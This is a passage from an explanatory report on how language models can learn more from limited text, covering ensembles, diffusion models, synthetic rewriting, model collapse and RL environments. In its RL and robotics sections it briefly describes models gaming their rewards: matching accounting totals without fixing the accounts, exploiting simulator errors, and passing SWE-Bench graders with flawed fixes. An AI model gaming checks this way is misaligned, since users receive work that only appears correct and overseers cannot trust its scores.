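| One regularised model of unlimited size | 3.43 | Estimated limit |
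| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 | Estimated limit |
| The same, with settings chosen for ensembles | 3.27 | Estimated limit |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | Estimated limit |

An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models already did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Ensembles did best when each member was trained with more passes over the data and less weight decay than is best for a single model, even though this made each member worse on its own. These settings lowered the estimated loss limit for ensembles of 300-million-parameter models from 3.34 to 3.27.

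Kim and colleagues converted these losses into amounts of text by training models with the standard recipe on up to 1.6 billion tokens. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text, or just over a billion tokens, to reach a loss of 3.17. That recipe already repeats its text the best number of times, so this saving is in addition to the benefit of repetition.

The 3.17 is less certain than the 3.43 because it relies on extrapolating to infinitely many models and to infinitely large ones. But most of the saving doesn't depend on those two extrapolations. The best ensemble actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the standard recipe trained on 3.75 times as much text. A single model of that size matched the standard recipe trained on 2.09 times as much.

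An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as a single model, so the researchers also tried distillation. They trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the original 200 million tokens and text generated by the eight models. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for a single regularised model of the same size and 3.32 for the ensemble. Distillation therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's gain with an eighth of the compute needed to run it. It doesn't reduce the compute needed for training, because the developer still has to train all eight models first.

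The paper's largest figure, a 17.5-fold improvement, comes from a different experiment. Kim and colleagues took a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had already pretrained and trained it further on mathematical text. Eight copies trained several times on about 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained once on all 73 billion tokens with the original settings. The 17.5-fold figure is based on test scores in one subject, for a model that had already been trained on a large amount of text.

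The two models were also trained with different settings. Smaller batches alone raised the score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens didn't use them. The 17.5 figure is useful evidence for developers who want to teach an existing model a subject from a small collection of text, but it is weak evidence of how much text they could save when pretraining a model from scratch.

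### Do diffusion models learn more from repeated text?

Standard language models predict text from left to right. A diffusion language model instead learns to fill in blanks. During training, the program hides a random share of the tokens, sometimes a few and sometimes nearly all, and the model predicts them from the tokens that remain on both sides. To write, the model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps. Each training pass over a sentence hides different words, so the model gets a somewhat new exercise from the same text.

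*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that diffusion models overtake standard ones when both train on the same limited text for long enough. In the largest test, a 1.7-billion-parameter diffusion model made about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code and beat a standard model trained under the same conditions. A smaller diffusion model trained on only a billion tokens of ordinary text scored more than 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) made the same case, but also cites an estimate that diffusion models may need up to 16 times as much compute as standard models when each token appears only once.

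Researchers disagreed about the reason. Ni and colleagues credited the ability to predict tokens in any order, the extra compute and the changing blanks. In their tests, adding random noise to a standard model's training helped but didn't close the gap. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traces most of the benefit to randomly removing tokens from the input, and reports that standard models do as well or better with similar token removal and weight decay.

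The earlier comparisons had used the usual weight decay of 0.1 for both types of model, so Xu and colleagues then tested whether this was too little for the standard models. They trained models of 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens.

| Weight decay | Standard model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

With the usual setting, the diffusion model did clearly better, as in the earlier work. Strong weight decay improved both models and removed the gap, with similar results at 140 and 664 million parameters. The standard model's loss was then slightly lower, but this doesn't show that it is better, because the diffusion model's measured loss is only an upper bound. Xu and colleagues had also chosen the strong settings for the standard model and applied only the weight decay to the diffusion model.

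So most of the reported advantage probably came from poor settings for the standard models. But the comparison covers only 100 million tokens. Researchers would need to rerun the test on 10 billion tokens of code, with strong weight decay for both models, to learn whether diffusion has an advantage there.

Xu and colleagues' method, the second run with randomly blanked-out tokens that is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text, still lowered the loss at every model size they tried, even with strong weight decay. The reduction grew from about 0.006 for 72 million parameters to 0.03 for 1.4 billion, as expected if large models memorise more. It was greatest for common words that followed unusual text, such as rare names or fragments of foreign words. A model that has memorised a page can use such details to recognise it, and the blanks make that harder.

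### Why model size and data size interact

Because the Chinchilla law has separate terms for limited model size and limited text, it predicts that cutting the text from 400 million tokens to 100 million raises the loss by the same amount for small and large models. Xu and colleagues found that the loss rose more for large models. Their formula, SoftQ, has five constants, as Chinchilla's does, but it treats the scarcer resource as a bottleneck. Extra text hardly lowers the loss if the model is too small to learn much more, and extra parameters do little if text is the limit. The bottleneck is "soft" because the change between these cases is gradual.

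SoftQ predicted their results better than the Chinchilla law or the 2023 formula for repeated text. It also fitted Kim and colleagues' separately collected results better. This matters for the earlier calculation that an infinitely large model could save only about 85% to 90% of the text, because that calculation relied on separate terms for model size and data. SoftQ covers heavy repetition with models much larger than the Chinchilla ratio would give, so it doesn't directly replace that estimate. But it means that a data saving measured on small models may not hold for large ones.

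### A contest to learn the most from 100 million tokens

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest for data efficiency. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and as much time as they like, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. Most such contests instead reward the fastest training. In March 2026 the company reported that an ensemble of ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much data.

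*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build such an ensemble with less computation. The method saves many versions of the same model during one long run instead of training every model from scratch. Every two passes through the data, the training program makes the updates large again, which pushes the model away from its current solution. It then gradually reduces them until the model settles on another solution, and saves that version. Each new version also learns to imitate the previous version's predictions, and a short final step sets how much weight each version gets.

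The earlier method trained eight separate models for 32 passes each, 256 passes in all, and reached a loss of 3.05. The new method reached the same loss after about 56 passes. After 960 passes, its loss fell to 2.99, which Mandal and colleagues estimate is a 12.9-fold data saving. They estimate a saving of about 16-fold on three simple tests of reading and general knowledge.

These are the largest data savings anyone has reported for pretraining from scratch, but they took a lot of computation. Over 960 passes, the models processed 96 billion tokens to learn what a standard model would learn from about 1.3 billion. They also ran a third of their layers five times for each token, which added further computation. The full ensemble takes a lot of computation to use as well. The best version at 256 passes combined 128 saved models, although 16 did nearly as well, and Mandal and colleagues didn't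 try to distil the ensemble into a single model.

### Do the savings multiply?

Some of the reported savings combine, but figures such as 5.17 for Kim and colleagues' methods and 1.3 for random blanks can't necessarily be multiplied together. Kim and colleagues estimate that weight decay saves a factor of 2.29 and that adding ensembles raises this to 5.17, so ensembles contribute another factor of about 2.3. Random blanks also improved models that already had strong weight decay.

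The benefits of other methods overlap because they all prevent memorisation. For example, strong weight decay removed most of the apparent benefit of diffusion. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found several more overlaps with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a billion unique tokens. Reducing the batch from the standard 512 sequences to 64 lowered the loss from 3.124 to 2.977. Smaller batches make the updates noisier, which probably keeps the model from fitting the text too closely.

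Min also tried cutting the documents into new sequences for every pass, so the model never saw exactly the same sequence twice. This lowered the loss by 0.060 with the large batch but only by 0.006 with the small one. Strong weight decay also mattered less with the small batch. Kim and colleagues had already chosen fairly small batches, so adding Min's methods to theirs would probably help, but less than the separate results suggest.

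The 5-fold and 13-fold savings can't be multiplied together either, because both rely on repetition, strong regularisation and ensembles, and they are measured against different standard models. A combined saving of 10 to 15 times is plausible for collections of about 100 million tokens. That is still far smaller than the gap between models and people, which is at least several thousandfold by most counts of words.

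### Larger collections and their cost

Researchers have tested plain repetition on fairly large collections. Muennighoff and colleagues used up to 44 billion unique tokens for the four-pass comparison, and Lovelace and colleagues tried up to 16 passes on as many as 6 billion. Researchers have tested the stronger methods only on much smaller collections. Kim and colleagues went up to 1.6 billion tokens and found a saving of about five times at every size, with no sign of a decline. Min went up to 3 billion tokens, but Qwen3's training set is 12,000 times that size.

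Kim and colleagues expect the saving to last because the curves they fitted for each method have nearly the same shape. If both methods' losses follow E + A/D^α, where D is the amount of text, and the better method has a smaller A but the same E and α, then it always needs the same fraction of the other's text to reach the same loss. But they fitted each curve to only four amounts of text, and a small difference in α would make the saving grow or shrink considerably over a 10,000-fold increase in text.

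Such extrapolations can differ widely. Min estimated that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion unique tokens, would keep improving for about 214 passes. Qin and colleagues' constants imply that repeating those 10 trillion tokens forever would be worth only 2.5 trillion new ones, and that the model would gain nearly all of that after two or three passes. Neither group had trained anything close to that size, and Min describes the example as illustrative.

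Time would be a greater obstacle than compute in Min's example. The 214 passes would take about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than twice the estimate for Grok 4. But small batches require many updates, about 340 million here, and each must finish before the next can start. At 2.1 seconds per update, training would take 22.6 years on about 6,100 chips. Min projects that splitting the model across eight times as many chips would make training 3.75 times as fast, reducing the time to about six years, and that splitting it further wouldn't help. To speed up training further, the developer would have to use larger batches and accept a higher loss. Even when time is limited, larger batches can give worse results. In one of Min's tests, a small batch on 16 chips gave a lower loss than a larger batch on more chips in the same time.

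Kim and colleagues' approach has a different problem at that scale, because it needs very large models. Their biggest had seven parameters for every unique token. At that ratio, Qwen3's training set would require a model of about 250 trillion parameters. Training it for eight passes, as they did with their biggest model, would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly 900 times as much as Grok 4, and an ensemble would multiply the compute again. Developers could use a lower ratio, but they would save less text. The models they sell are often heavily overtrained and too small to memorise much, so methods that prevent memorisation do little for them, except perhaps when used to train a larger model that is then distilled into a smaller one.

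For now, these methods are therefore most useful where text is scarce. The largest Armenian web collection mentioned earlier has 5.8 billion tokens, only two to four times as many as the largest collections in Kim's and Min's experiments. At seven parameters per token, a model trained on it would have about 41 billion parameters, and eight passes through the text would take about 10²² FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of the compute DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022. If the methods still cut the text needed fivefold, the model would learn as much as a standard one would from almost 30 billion tokens of Armenian.

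## Can models make the data they lack?

A developer who is short of text can also have a model write more. Some already do this on a large scale. For Trinity Large's pretraining collections, Arcee's supplier generated more than five times as much synthetic text as DeepMind used in total to train Chinchilla. Whether a model can learn anything new from another model's text depends on where the information in that text comes from.

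### Where the new information comes from

The simplest method is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites an existing document in another style. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) used a program to turn a sentence about the military origins of the Delphi method, a way of pooling experts' judgements, into a question and answer about where the method came from. Rephrasing adds no facts to those in the original document, but it gives the model being trained practice at recalling the same fact from a different cue.

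A strong model can also write new text from its own knowledge to teach a weaker one. Communications of the ACM's *Data Quality May Be All You Need* describes Phi-1, a small Microsoft coding model from 2023 that trained partly on textbook passages written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Phi-1 trained for only four days on 7 billion tokens and beat models ten times its size, with one exception. The passages passed on knowledge that GPT-3.5 had learned from a far larger body of text. Developers can use this method to catch up with relatively little training, but the developer of the strongest model has no better teacher.

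A model can also make many attempts at a task while a checker keeps only the successes as training data. Suppose it writes 20 programs, and running them shows that three work. Knowing which three work is new information that didn't have to come from a stronger model. This method can therefore make a model better than its teachers, but only on tasks where a checker can tell good attempts from bad ones.

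### What rewritten text is worth

In *BeyondWeb*, Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to extend 10 billion tokens of web text. They work for DatologyAI, which sells data curation. Each model had a billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens, half of them the original text. The table shows where the other half came from and each model's average score on 14 tests.

| Other 10 billion tokens | Average score |
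|---|---|
| The same text again | 45.5% |
| New human text | 46.2% |
| A model's continuations of the text | 46.2% |
| A model's summaries | 46.7% |
| BeyondWeb's rewrites in many styles | 50.4% |

On these tests, the varied rewrites improved scores more than the same amount of new human text did. The rewriting model had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and may have added some of its own knowledge to the text. If that explained the gain, better rewriters should have produced much better text, but they didn't. Replacing a 1-billion-parameter rewriter with a 3-billion-parameter one raised the score from 47.3% to 48.8%, and using one with 8 billion added only another 0.4 points. Among four rewriters of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the one with the lowest test scores of its own produced the most useful text.

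The form of the text probably matters more. The tests consist of questions, while less than 3% of web text is conversational. This mismatch can't be the whole explanation either, because raising the share of natural conversation to half improved scores by less than a point. Models trained on rewrites in a single style improved quickly and then levelled off, while those trained on a variety of styles kept improving for longer.

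The largest speedup in *BeyondWeb* is 7.7-fold. An 8-billion-parameter model trained partly on the rewrites needed 23 billion tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection. But the company made its rewrites from carefully selected pages, so the speedup comes from both selection and rewriting. The speedup was 2.7-fold over an Nvidia collection that also used selected and rewritten pages.

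Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models at Meta to measure how synthetic data affects loss. With larger training budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster. Entirely new textbook-style text was worse than web text when used alone and helped only as a minority of the mixture. The web text in these comparisons was unfiltered, so part of the benefit again came from cleaning it up.

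### Do the gains last in larger models?

Qin and colleagues, whose law puts a ceiling on the value of repeated text, fitted the same kind of law to paraphrased text. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote up to 16 paraphrases of each document. The table uses their constants to show how much new text unlimited paraphrasing or repetition could replace, at 20 unique tokens per parameter.

| Model size | Unique text | Ceiling for paraphrases | Ceiling for repetition |
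|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 1 billion tokens | 18 billion | 11 billion |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 9 billion | 48 billion |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 4 billion | 204 billion |

For the 600-million-parameter model, one paraphrase of every document is worth about 54% as much as the same amount of new text, and further paraphrases add little. At 7 billion parameters, paraphrasing appears nearly useless, but that result is a long extrapolation, as are the estimates for repetition at large scale.

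In October 2026 a much larger experiment contradicted it. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, trained 22-billion-parameter models on mixtures containing 0%, 32%, 50% or 100% rewritten text. They measured loss in bits per byte, which works like loss per token but doesn't depend on how a model splits up text. The 32% mixture had the lowest loss, 0.983 compared with 1.061 for human text alone. Their scaling law had predicted from much smaller runs that this mixture would do best.

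Fresh text was plentiful in this experiment, so the rewrites took the place of human text, and they still lowered the loss. In Qin and colleagues' law, a paraphrased token is worth at most as much as a fresh one, so the law can't represent this result. By the usual estimates, producing the rewrites with a 1.7-billion-parameter model added less than 2% to the compute used to train the large model.

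Most of the gain came from subjects that the human text covered poorly. Loss on a collection of programming languages fell from 1.106 to 0.694, which accounts for a third of the average improvement over 16 collections. On Wikipedia articles it fell only from 0.726 to 0.716, and on a standard collection of cleaned web pages it didn't fall at all. The rewriter had trained on a lot of code, while the human text contained little, so part of the gain on code probably came from what the rewriter had already learned. The large model still did better than the rewriter on 10 of the 16 collections, with a tenth of the training compute.

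The best share of rewrites depends on the compute budget, the subject and the quality of the original text. For general text, it rose from less than 10% in the smallest runs to 32% in the largest, where the fitted law levels off. For mathematics and code, it reached 100%. With DCLM, a better web collection, it was only about 8%. Even in mathematics, adding more synthetic text eventually stops helping. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes a method for turning web pages into mathematical training data. Roberts and colleagues report that the method's gains levelled off at around 300 billion tokens.

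### Rewriting without outside knowledge

A developer at the frontier can't use a rewriter that contains more knowledge than its own model. Roberts and colleagues simulated this limit by pretraining a rewriter, the same size as the final model, on 5 billion tokens of human text. They then used 1,000 examples from a stronger model to teach it how to rewrite. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, training on a mixture of the original text and rewrites beat the best run that only repeated the originals.

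Rewriting helped more when the developer had more compute. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share rose from 13% with enough compute for three passes over the text to 71% with enough for 24. Very little outside knowledge could have entered through the rewrites, so the model must have learned more from the same facts, even though the rewrites contained mistakes. One rewrite turned a caption explaining that certain "predator" bacteria kill their prey without eating it into a table and a question with the incorrect answer that the bacteria eat their prey.

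Yu and Xiong used RL to train their rewriter to avoid such errors, rewarding it for writing well, staying faithful to the source and producing text from which the current model could still learn. Whenever the model stopped improving, they updated the rewriter and generated a new batch. With a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule calls for, this method could replace 3.4 to 5.2 times as much unique text as plain repetition could, judged by scores on nine tests. For the two larger models, of 1.1 and 2 billion parameters, it also beat training on new human text.

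Their rewriter had already been pretrained on a far larger collection, so it may have added some knowledge of its own even though it was rewarded for faithfulness. Both groups started with at most 5 billion human-written tokens. Their results are good evidence that training repeatedly on a small collection leaves much of its content unused, but a developer with 30 trillion tokens can't count on the same multiple.

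### Model collapse

Errors could build up if each generation of models trains on text from the one before. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, Nature, 2024) tested this by training a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia articles, having it generate a new dataset, training the next model on that, and repeating the process for several generations. Nearly all the later models tended to repeat phrases, according to Scimex's *Using AI to train AI could cause them to collapse*. In one example, a passage that began with medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits by the ninth generation.

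When models train on other models' output, rare cases vanish first, and chance alone is enough to explain why. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 10,000 sentences, and each model generates 10,000 sentences to train the next. Even if a model learns every frequency perfectly, there is a 37% chance that its output won't include the phrase. The next model then has no examples of the phrase to learn from, so the phrase is lost. After five generations, 73% of such phrases are gone, while a phrase a hundred times as common almost always survives.

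Real models don't lose phrases quite so completely, because they give some probability to sentences they have never seen. A lost phrase can therefore return occasionally, but the model can also produce nonsense. Developers often make the loss worse by having models favour their most likely words, which makes the output more reliable but less varied.

The models in the Nature experiment deteriorated less than the word "collapse" suggests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, rose and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above its starting point. That is an increase of about 0.12 to 0.41 in loss, the measure used in scaling laws. This is a serious decline for a language model, but the models did not become useless.

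### Why keeping human text helps

In the alarming experiments, each generation's output replaced the earlier data. Developers don't have to do that. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained small language models on children's stories in two ways. When each new synthetic collection replaced the last, the loss kept rising. When they added it to everything before, the loss stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests the effect of keeping the original data, not of keeping human writing in particular.)

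They also worked out the difference for a simple linear model. Let the squared error of the first model be 1, and let every generation add the same amount of data. If new data replace the old, each generation adds a full new dose of random error, and after n generations the error is

1 + 1 + 1 + … = n

If the developer keeps everything, the newest batch makes up only half of the data in the second generation, a third in the next and so on. Its random errors therefore shift the model by only a half or a third as much, and squaring these fractions gives

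1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

After a hundred generations, the error is a hundred times the original in the first case and less than 1.64 times in the second. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the argument to other statistical models.

The larger amount of data doesn't explain this result. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the old data with ever-larger synthetic collections, the models still got worse, only more slowly. But keeping the original data didn't prevent all harm. Image models trained this way generated faces that still varied in major features but seemed to lose details such as glasses.

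*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that harm generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with the previous result, because an error can stop growing and still stay higher than it would have been with real data alone. *Strong Model Collapse* also held the total amount of data fixed in its main comparison, so each synthetic example replaced a real one. A developer who has run out of real text can add synthetic text without removing any real text.

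Schaeffer and colleagues found eight different definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, and argue that many disputes come from this confusion. They consider a catastrophic decline unlikely under realistic conditions, but expect models to lose some rare material. The evidence best supports this view, with two qualifications. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that some kinds of model can collapse even when all the data are kept, if nothing ever corrects their errors. Kang and colleagues, who studied a single generation of synthetic data, found no decline with rephrased text, but with textbook-style text they did find the patterns that collapse theory predicts.

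Later work has settled that small amounts of synthetic text don't ruin a model, but that replacing human text with synthetic text in each new generation of models does harm them. Researchers don't yet know how much human text is enough. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats an adequate share of real data as critical to keeping models stable. Developers can still get human text from old web archives, and Roberts and colleagues took all of theirs from pages archived before 2023. The danger is greatest for new subjects, dialects and events, because no such archive exists for them.

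### Reinforcement learning as a source of data

Checking each piece of synthetic text is another way to correct errors, and RL does this at every step. Dwarkesh Patel describes RL as a kind of synthetic data generation in which the developer uses compute to generate attempts, a verifier picks out the good ones, and the model learns to produce more like them. In mathematics, the verifier may compare a final answer with the known one or run a proof through a checking program, and for code it runs tests.

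Where no such program exists, the developer can use another model as the judge, but judging the data can cost much more than writing it. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) itemises the cost of two synthetic post-training datasets. Generating 105,882 pairs of answers cost $15.56, and judging them cost $1,052.67. For 110,448 pairs of summaries, generation cost $12.64 and judging cost $2,111.78. Even so, each judged pair cost only one or two cents because a model did the judging, and that model's judgments may still be wrong.

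RL also needs some successes to start from. If a model has probability p of solving a task, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model's success rate on a problem is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct solution. At one in a million, the chance is only 0.1%, and the model will usually learn nothing from all those attempts, because a verifier can recognise a correct solution but can't supply one.

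Long tasks make this problem much worse. If a model must get all 50 steps of a task right and succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it will finish the task about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it will finish about once in 13. A modest improvement at each step can therefore turn a task the model almost never completes into one it can learn from.

### Buying demonstrations and practice tasks

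Expert demonstrations provide that improvement. An accountant might record each step of closing a company's books and explain the choices made. The model first learns to imitate such examples, which raises its success rate enough for RL to work. A demonstration also carries far more information than a score for the whole task, because it shows what to do at every step, while the score shows only whether the result was right.

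The developer then needs tasks for the model to practise on. Each task, which companies call an RL environment, includes a starting situation, the tools the model may use, a goal and a way to score the result. For the accountant's work, it could be a set of messy accounts, a spreadsheet program and a script that checks the final totals. Writing these tasks takes skill, since a careless scoring script will reward the model for making the totals match without fixing the accounts.

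*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites Mechanize, a company that makes such tasks, as describing an engineer who spends a week building an environment to fix a single failure seen in a leading model. At an assumed cost of $5,000 for the engineer's week, 10,000 environments would cost $50 million. A model can attempt each one thousands of times, so the cost per attempt is small, but someone still has to notice every failure and design a task around it.

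Patel's 2026 figure of billions of dollars a year for this industry's revenue combines demonstrations and environments. It excludes what AI companies spend on their own staff for this work and on compute for all the attempts, so the full cost of making data this way must be higher.

That spending makes data shortages depend on the skill. An AI company can buy data for a skill if experts can demonstrate it and a program or judge can score attempts at a reasonable price. Data is hardest to buy for skills where attempts are slow or success is expensive to check.

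### Where attempts are slow or hard to check

Robots have no equivalent of the web to train on, because people didn't spend decades recording the forces and movements of ordinary work. Lorica says companies try to make up for this with video of people. One company used more than a million hours. Another project turned about 1,900 hours of first-person video into more than 18,000 hours of training data. Its software translated the human movements into robot movements, inserted robot arms into the pictures and filtered out bad results.

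This is the robotics version of rephrasing. It multiplies the material about ninefold, but the actions still come from the same 1,900 hours. Video also doesn't show how hard a hand grips, and a robot's hand is shaped differently from a person's. For these reasons, the developers combine the converted video with demonstrations on real robots.

RL on a real robot is slow. A thousand five-minute attempts at clearing a table would keep one robot busy for more than 83 hours, and someone would have to put the dishes back each time. A simulator can run the attempts quickly and without anyone resetting the table, but the robot may learn to exploit errors in how the simulator represents friction or soft objects. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations haven't yet made robots capable of complex,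 open-ended work.

Long projects in the real world have the same problem on a larger scale. A company that wanted data from a thousand year-long product launches would have to run all thousand. Each would yield one result for thousands of decisions, and that result would depend partly on luck. The company could instead check intermediate steps, such as whether a marketing plan looks sensible, but a plan that impresses a judge may still fail with customers.

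Even in programming, where checks are unusually good, a score can be a poor measure of the real goal. In the SWE-Bench test, models fix problems in real software. Reed cites a finding that the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that the automatic grader accepted. Training against such a grader would often reward a model for work that its users don't want.

Much professional knowledge also never gets written down. A negotiator may sense that the other side is about to give way but be unable to explain how they know. Books on negotiation contain advice and stories, but few complete records of what each person knew, said and did. Reed compares learning from such material to learning chess from commentary instead of from games. He thinks models became good at code so early partly because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself.

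### Can better learning replace practice?

Reed argues that most skills are in this position, and that better learning methods can't fix it. Models become good at what they can practise, but AI companies lack the records models would need to practise most kinds of work. If the relevant data don't exist, a model that learns a thousand times as much from each example still learns nothing. He guesses that without the internet, making models as good at programming as they are now would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour.

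Reed doesn't think simulation can supply the missing data either. A simulated market needs simulated customers, but companies learn what real customers want only by offering them something. An AI system that invents both the customers and the product can become very good at pleasing those customers without learning what real ones want. He therefore expects AI companies to teach models most skills by putting them to work throughout the economy and collecting the results.

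This argument is strong against the idea that a model could master every profession inside a data centre, but much weaker against a model that learns on the job. A new employee also starts with no record of that company's work, and often becomes useful within months. People even take on jobs they can't have practised, such as running a country, by relying on skills from other work. So experience in one field must be able to replace a good deal of practice in another, at least for a learner as efficient as a person.

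Data efficiency would also matter most where practice is slow. In programming, an AI developer can make up for inefficient learning by having the model make a million more attempts. That isn't possible in a business where each project takes a year, so progress depends on how much the model learns from each one. A model that learned better would still need real experience, but it could need a few dozen projects instead of thousands, which a single company might be able to supply.

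Reed answers that researchers can't develop such a learner without varied real problems to test it on. But they already have many kinds of problems with reliable checks, including mathematics, software, games and scientific calculations. They could train a learning method on some of these and measure how quickly it learns the others. If it learned unfamiliar fields from a handful of attempts, that would be good reason to try it in an office or a laboratory. It might still fail there, because feedback at work is slower and less clear than in a game. The company running the trial would also need customers willing to share their records.

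## What do scaling trends say against the case for less data?

Researchers who favour more data argue mainly from the history of AI. For decades, AI systems improved most when developers used more computing power and more examples, and designs meant to do without them usually fell behind. If that pattern holds, research on data efficiency may not be worth the effort. But the effects of more compute, larger datasets and better datasets are hard to separate in that history, and a shortage of text wouldn't affect all three equally.

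### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that make use of computation have been the most effective by a large margin over 70 years of AI research. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. The available computing power hardly changes during a typical research project, so researchers get the quickest results by building in what people already know. But it grows enormously over a somewhat longer period. If the same money buys twice as much computation every two years, it buys 32 times as much after ten, and a general method that can use all of it will beat a specialised one that can't.

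Chess is one of Sutton's examples. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched about 200 million positions a second. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to give their programs a human understanding of the game. Sutton recalls that they were dismayed and attributed the result to "brute force".

In 2019, advocates of less data recommended building in knowledge by hand, but this approach also lost out when models trained on the web learned common sense that nobody had managed to write down for them. But Sutton's lesson is about computation, and using more computation doesn't always require more data. Deep Blue won mainly by searching, not by studying more games. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Computation has also become cheaper for decades, but the amount people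 write doesn't double every two years.

Some methods for learning more from a fixed amount of text therefore fit the lesson well. Q Labs trained an ensemble of ten models on the same 100 million tokens, using a general method that improves with more computation. The lesson is an argument against saving data with hand-written rules, but it gives no reason to prefer a bigger dataset to spending more computation on the existing one.

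### Old methods, new data

Freethink's 2025 essay *There are no new ideas in AI* argues for data more directly. It matches four major advances with the data sources that they let developers use at scale for the first time.

| Advance | New source of data |
|---|---|
| Deep neural networks (AlexNet, 2012) | ImageNet's labelled photographs |
| Transformers and the first large language models (2017–2018) | Text from the web |
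| RL from human feedback (InstructGPT, 2022) | People's judgements of which answers are better |
| Reasoning models (OpenAI's o1, 2024) | Verifiers, such as calculators and compilers |

The underlying methods were old. Next-token training minimises a quantity from Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and post-training relies on a kind of RL that dates from 1992. The essay also describes researchers who spent about a year adjusting an alternative to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Their final model did about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. The essay concludes from this that a dataset limits how much any model can learn from it.

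There must be such a limit, but ordinary training doesn't come close to it, at least for small datasets. Kim and colleagues' best ensemble performed as well as ordinary training did with nearly four times as much text. So two designs that perform equally well under ordinary training may be missing the same things in the data.

Matching advances with data sources also can't show whether the method or the data mattered more. ImageNet appeared in 2009, three years before AlexNet, and the web had been growing for more than two decades before the transformer. Both were available for years before anyone had the methods and chips to use them fully. The author suggests that another architecture might have produced similar results if nobody had invented the transformer, which is plausible but hard to test.

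Verifiers fit the argument least well, because a compiler only checks the model's own attempts and doesn't contain a stock of examples. If this process counts as a new source of data, almost any advance could be credited to data, and the argument would no longer imply that developers need more human text.

Video is one of the essay's candidates for the next source of data, since users upload about 500 hours to YouTube every minute, or about 263 million hours a year. Even if someone talked at 150 words a minute throughout every video, a year's transcripts would hold only about 3 trillion tokens, or 0.6% of the estimated text on the indexed web. Any large gain would have to come from the pictures and sound. In the second BabyLM Challenge, images didn't help models beat the baselines, but those models were tiny.

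### Did progress come from data or from model design?

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tried to measure how much model recipes and datasets had each contributed to that progress. They took a published recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe covers choices such as the architecture and the rule for updating the parameters. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the oldest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the recipe was OLMo 2's, and the datasets included Ultra-FineWeb, for which a classifier picked text from scrapes of the whole web.

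They trained combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Comparing them by loss would have been unfair, because each dataset prepares a model for a different kind of text. They repeated runs from different random starting points to reduce the noise.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing 2019 text with better text raised scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute would have, and improving the recipe raised them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two gains were also largely independent, so if better text adds six points to a score and a better recipe adds three, using both adds about nine. A formula that adds the two effects explains 88% of the variation in scores.

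### Why both sides can claim the result

The experiment mostly tested better data, though its result appears to support the case for more data. By the Chinchilla rule, the best use of 10¹⁹ FLOP is a model of about 290 million parameters trained on about 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText has more tokens than that. If Patel and Han's models were anywhere near that ratio, the larger size of the newer datasets can't have mattered much, and the gain came from which tokens the models were trained on.

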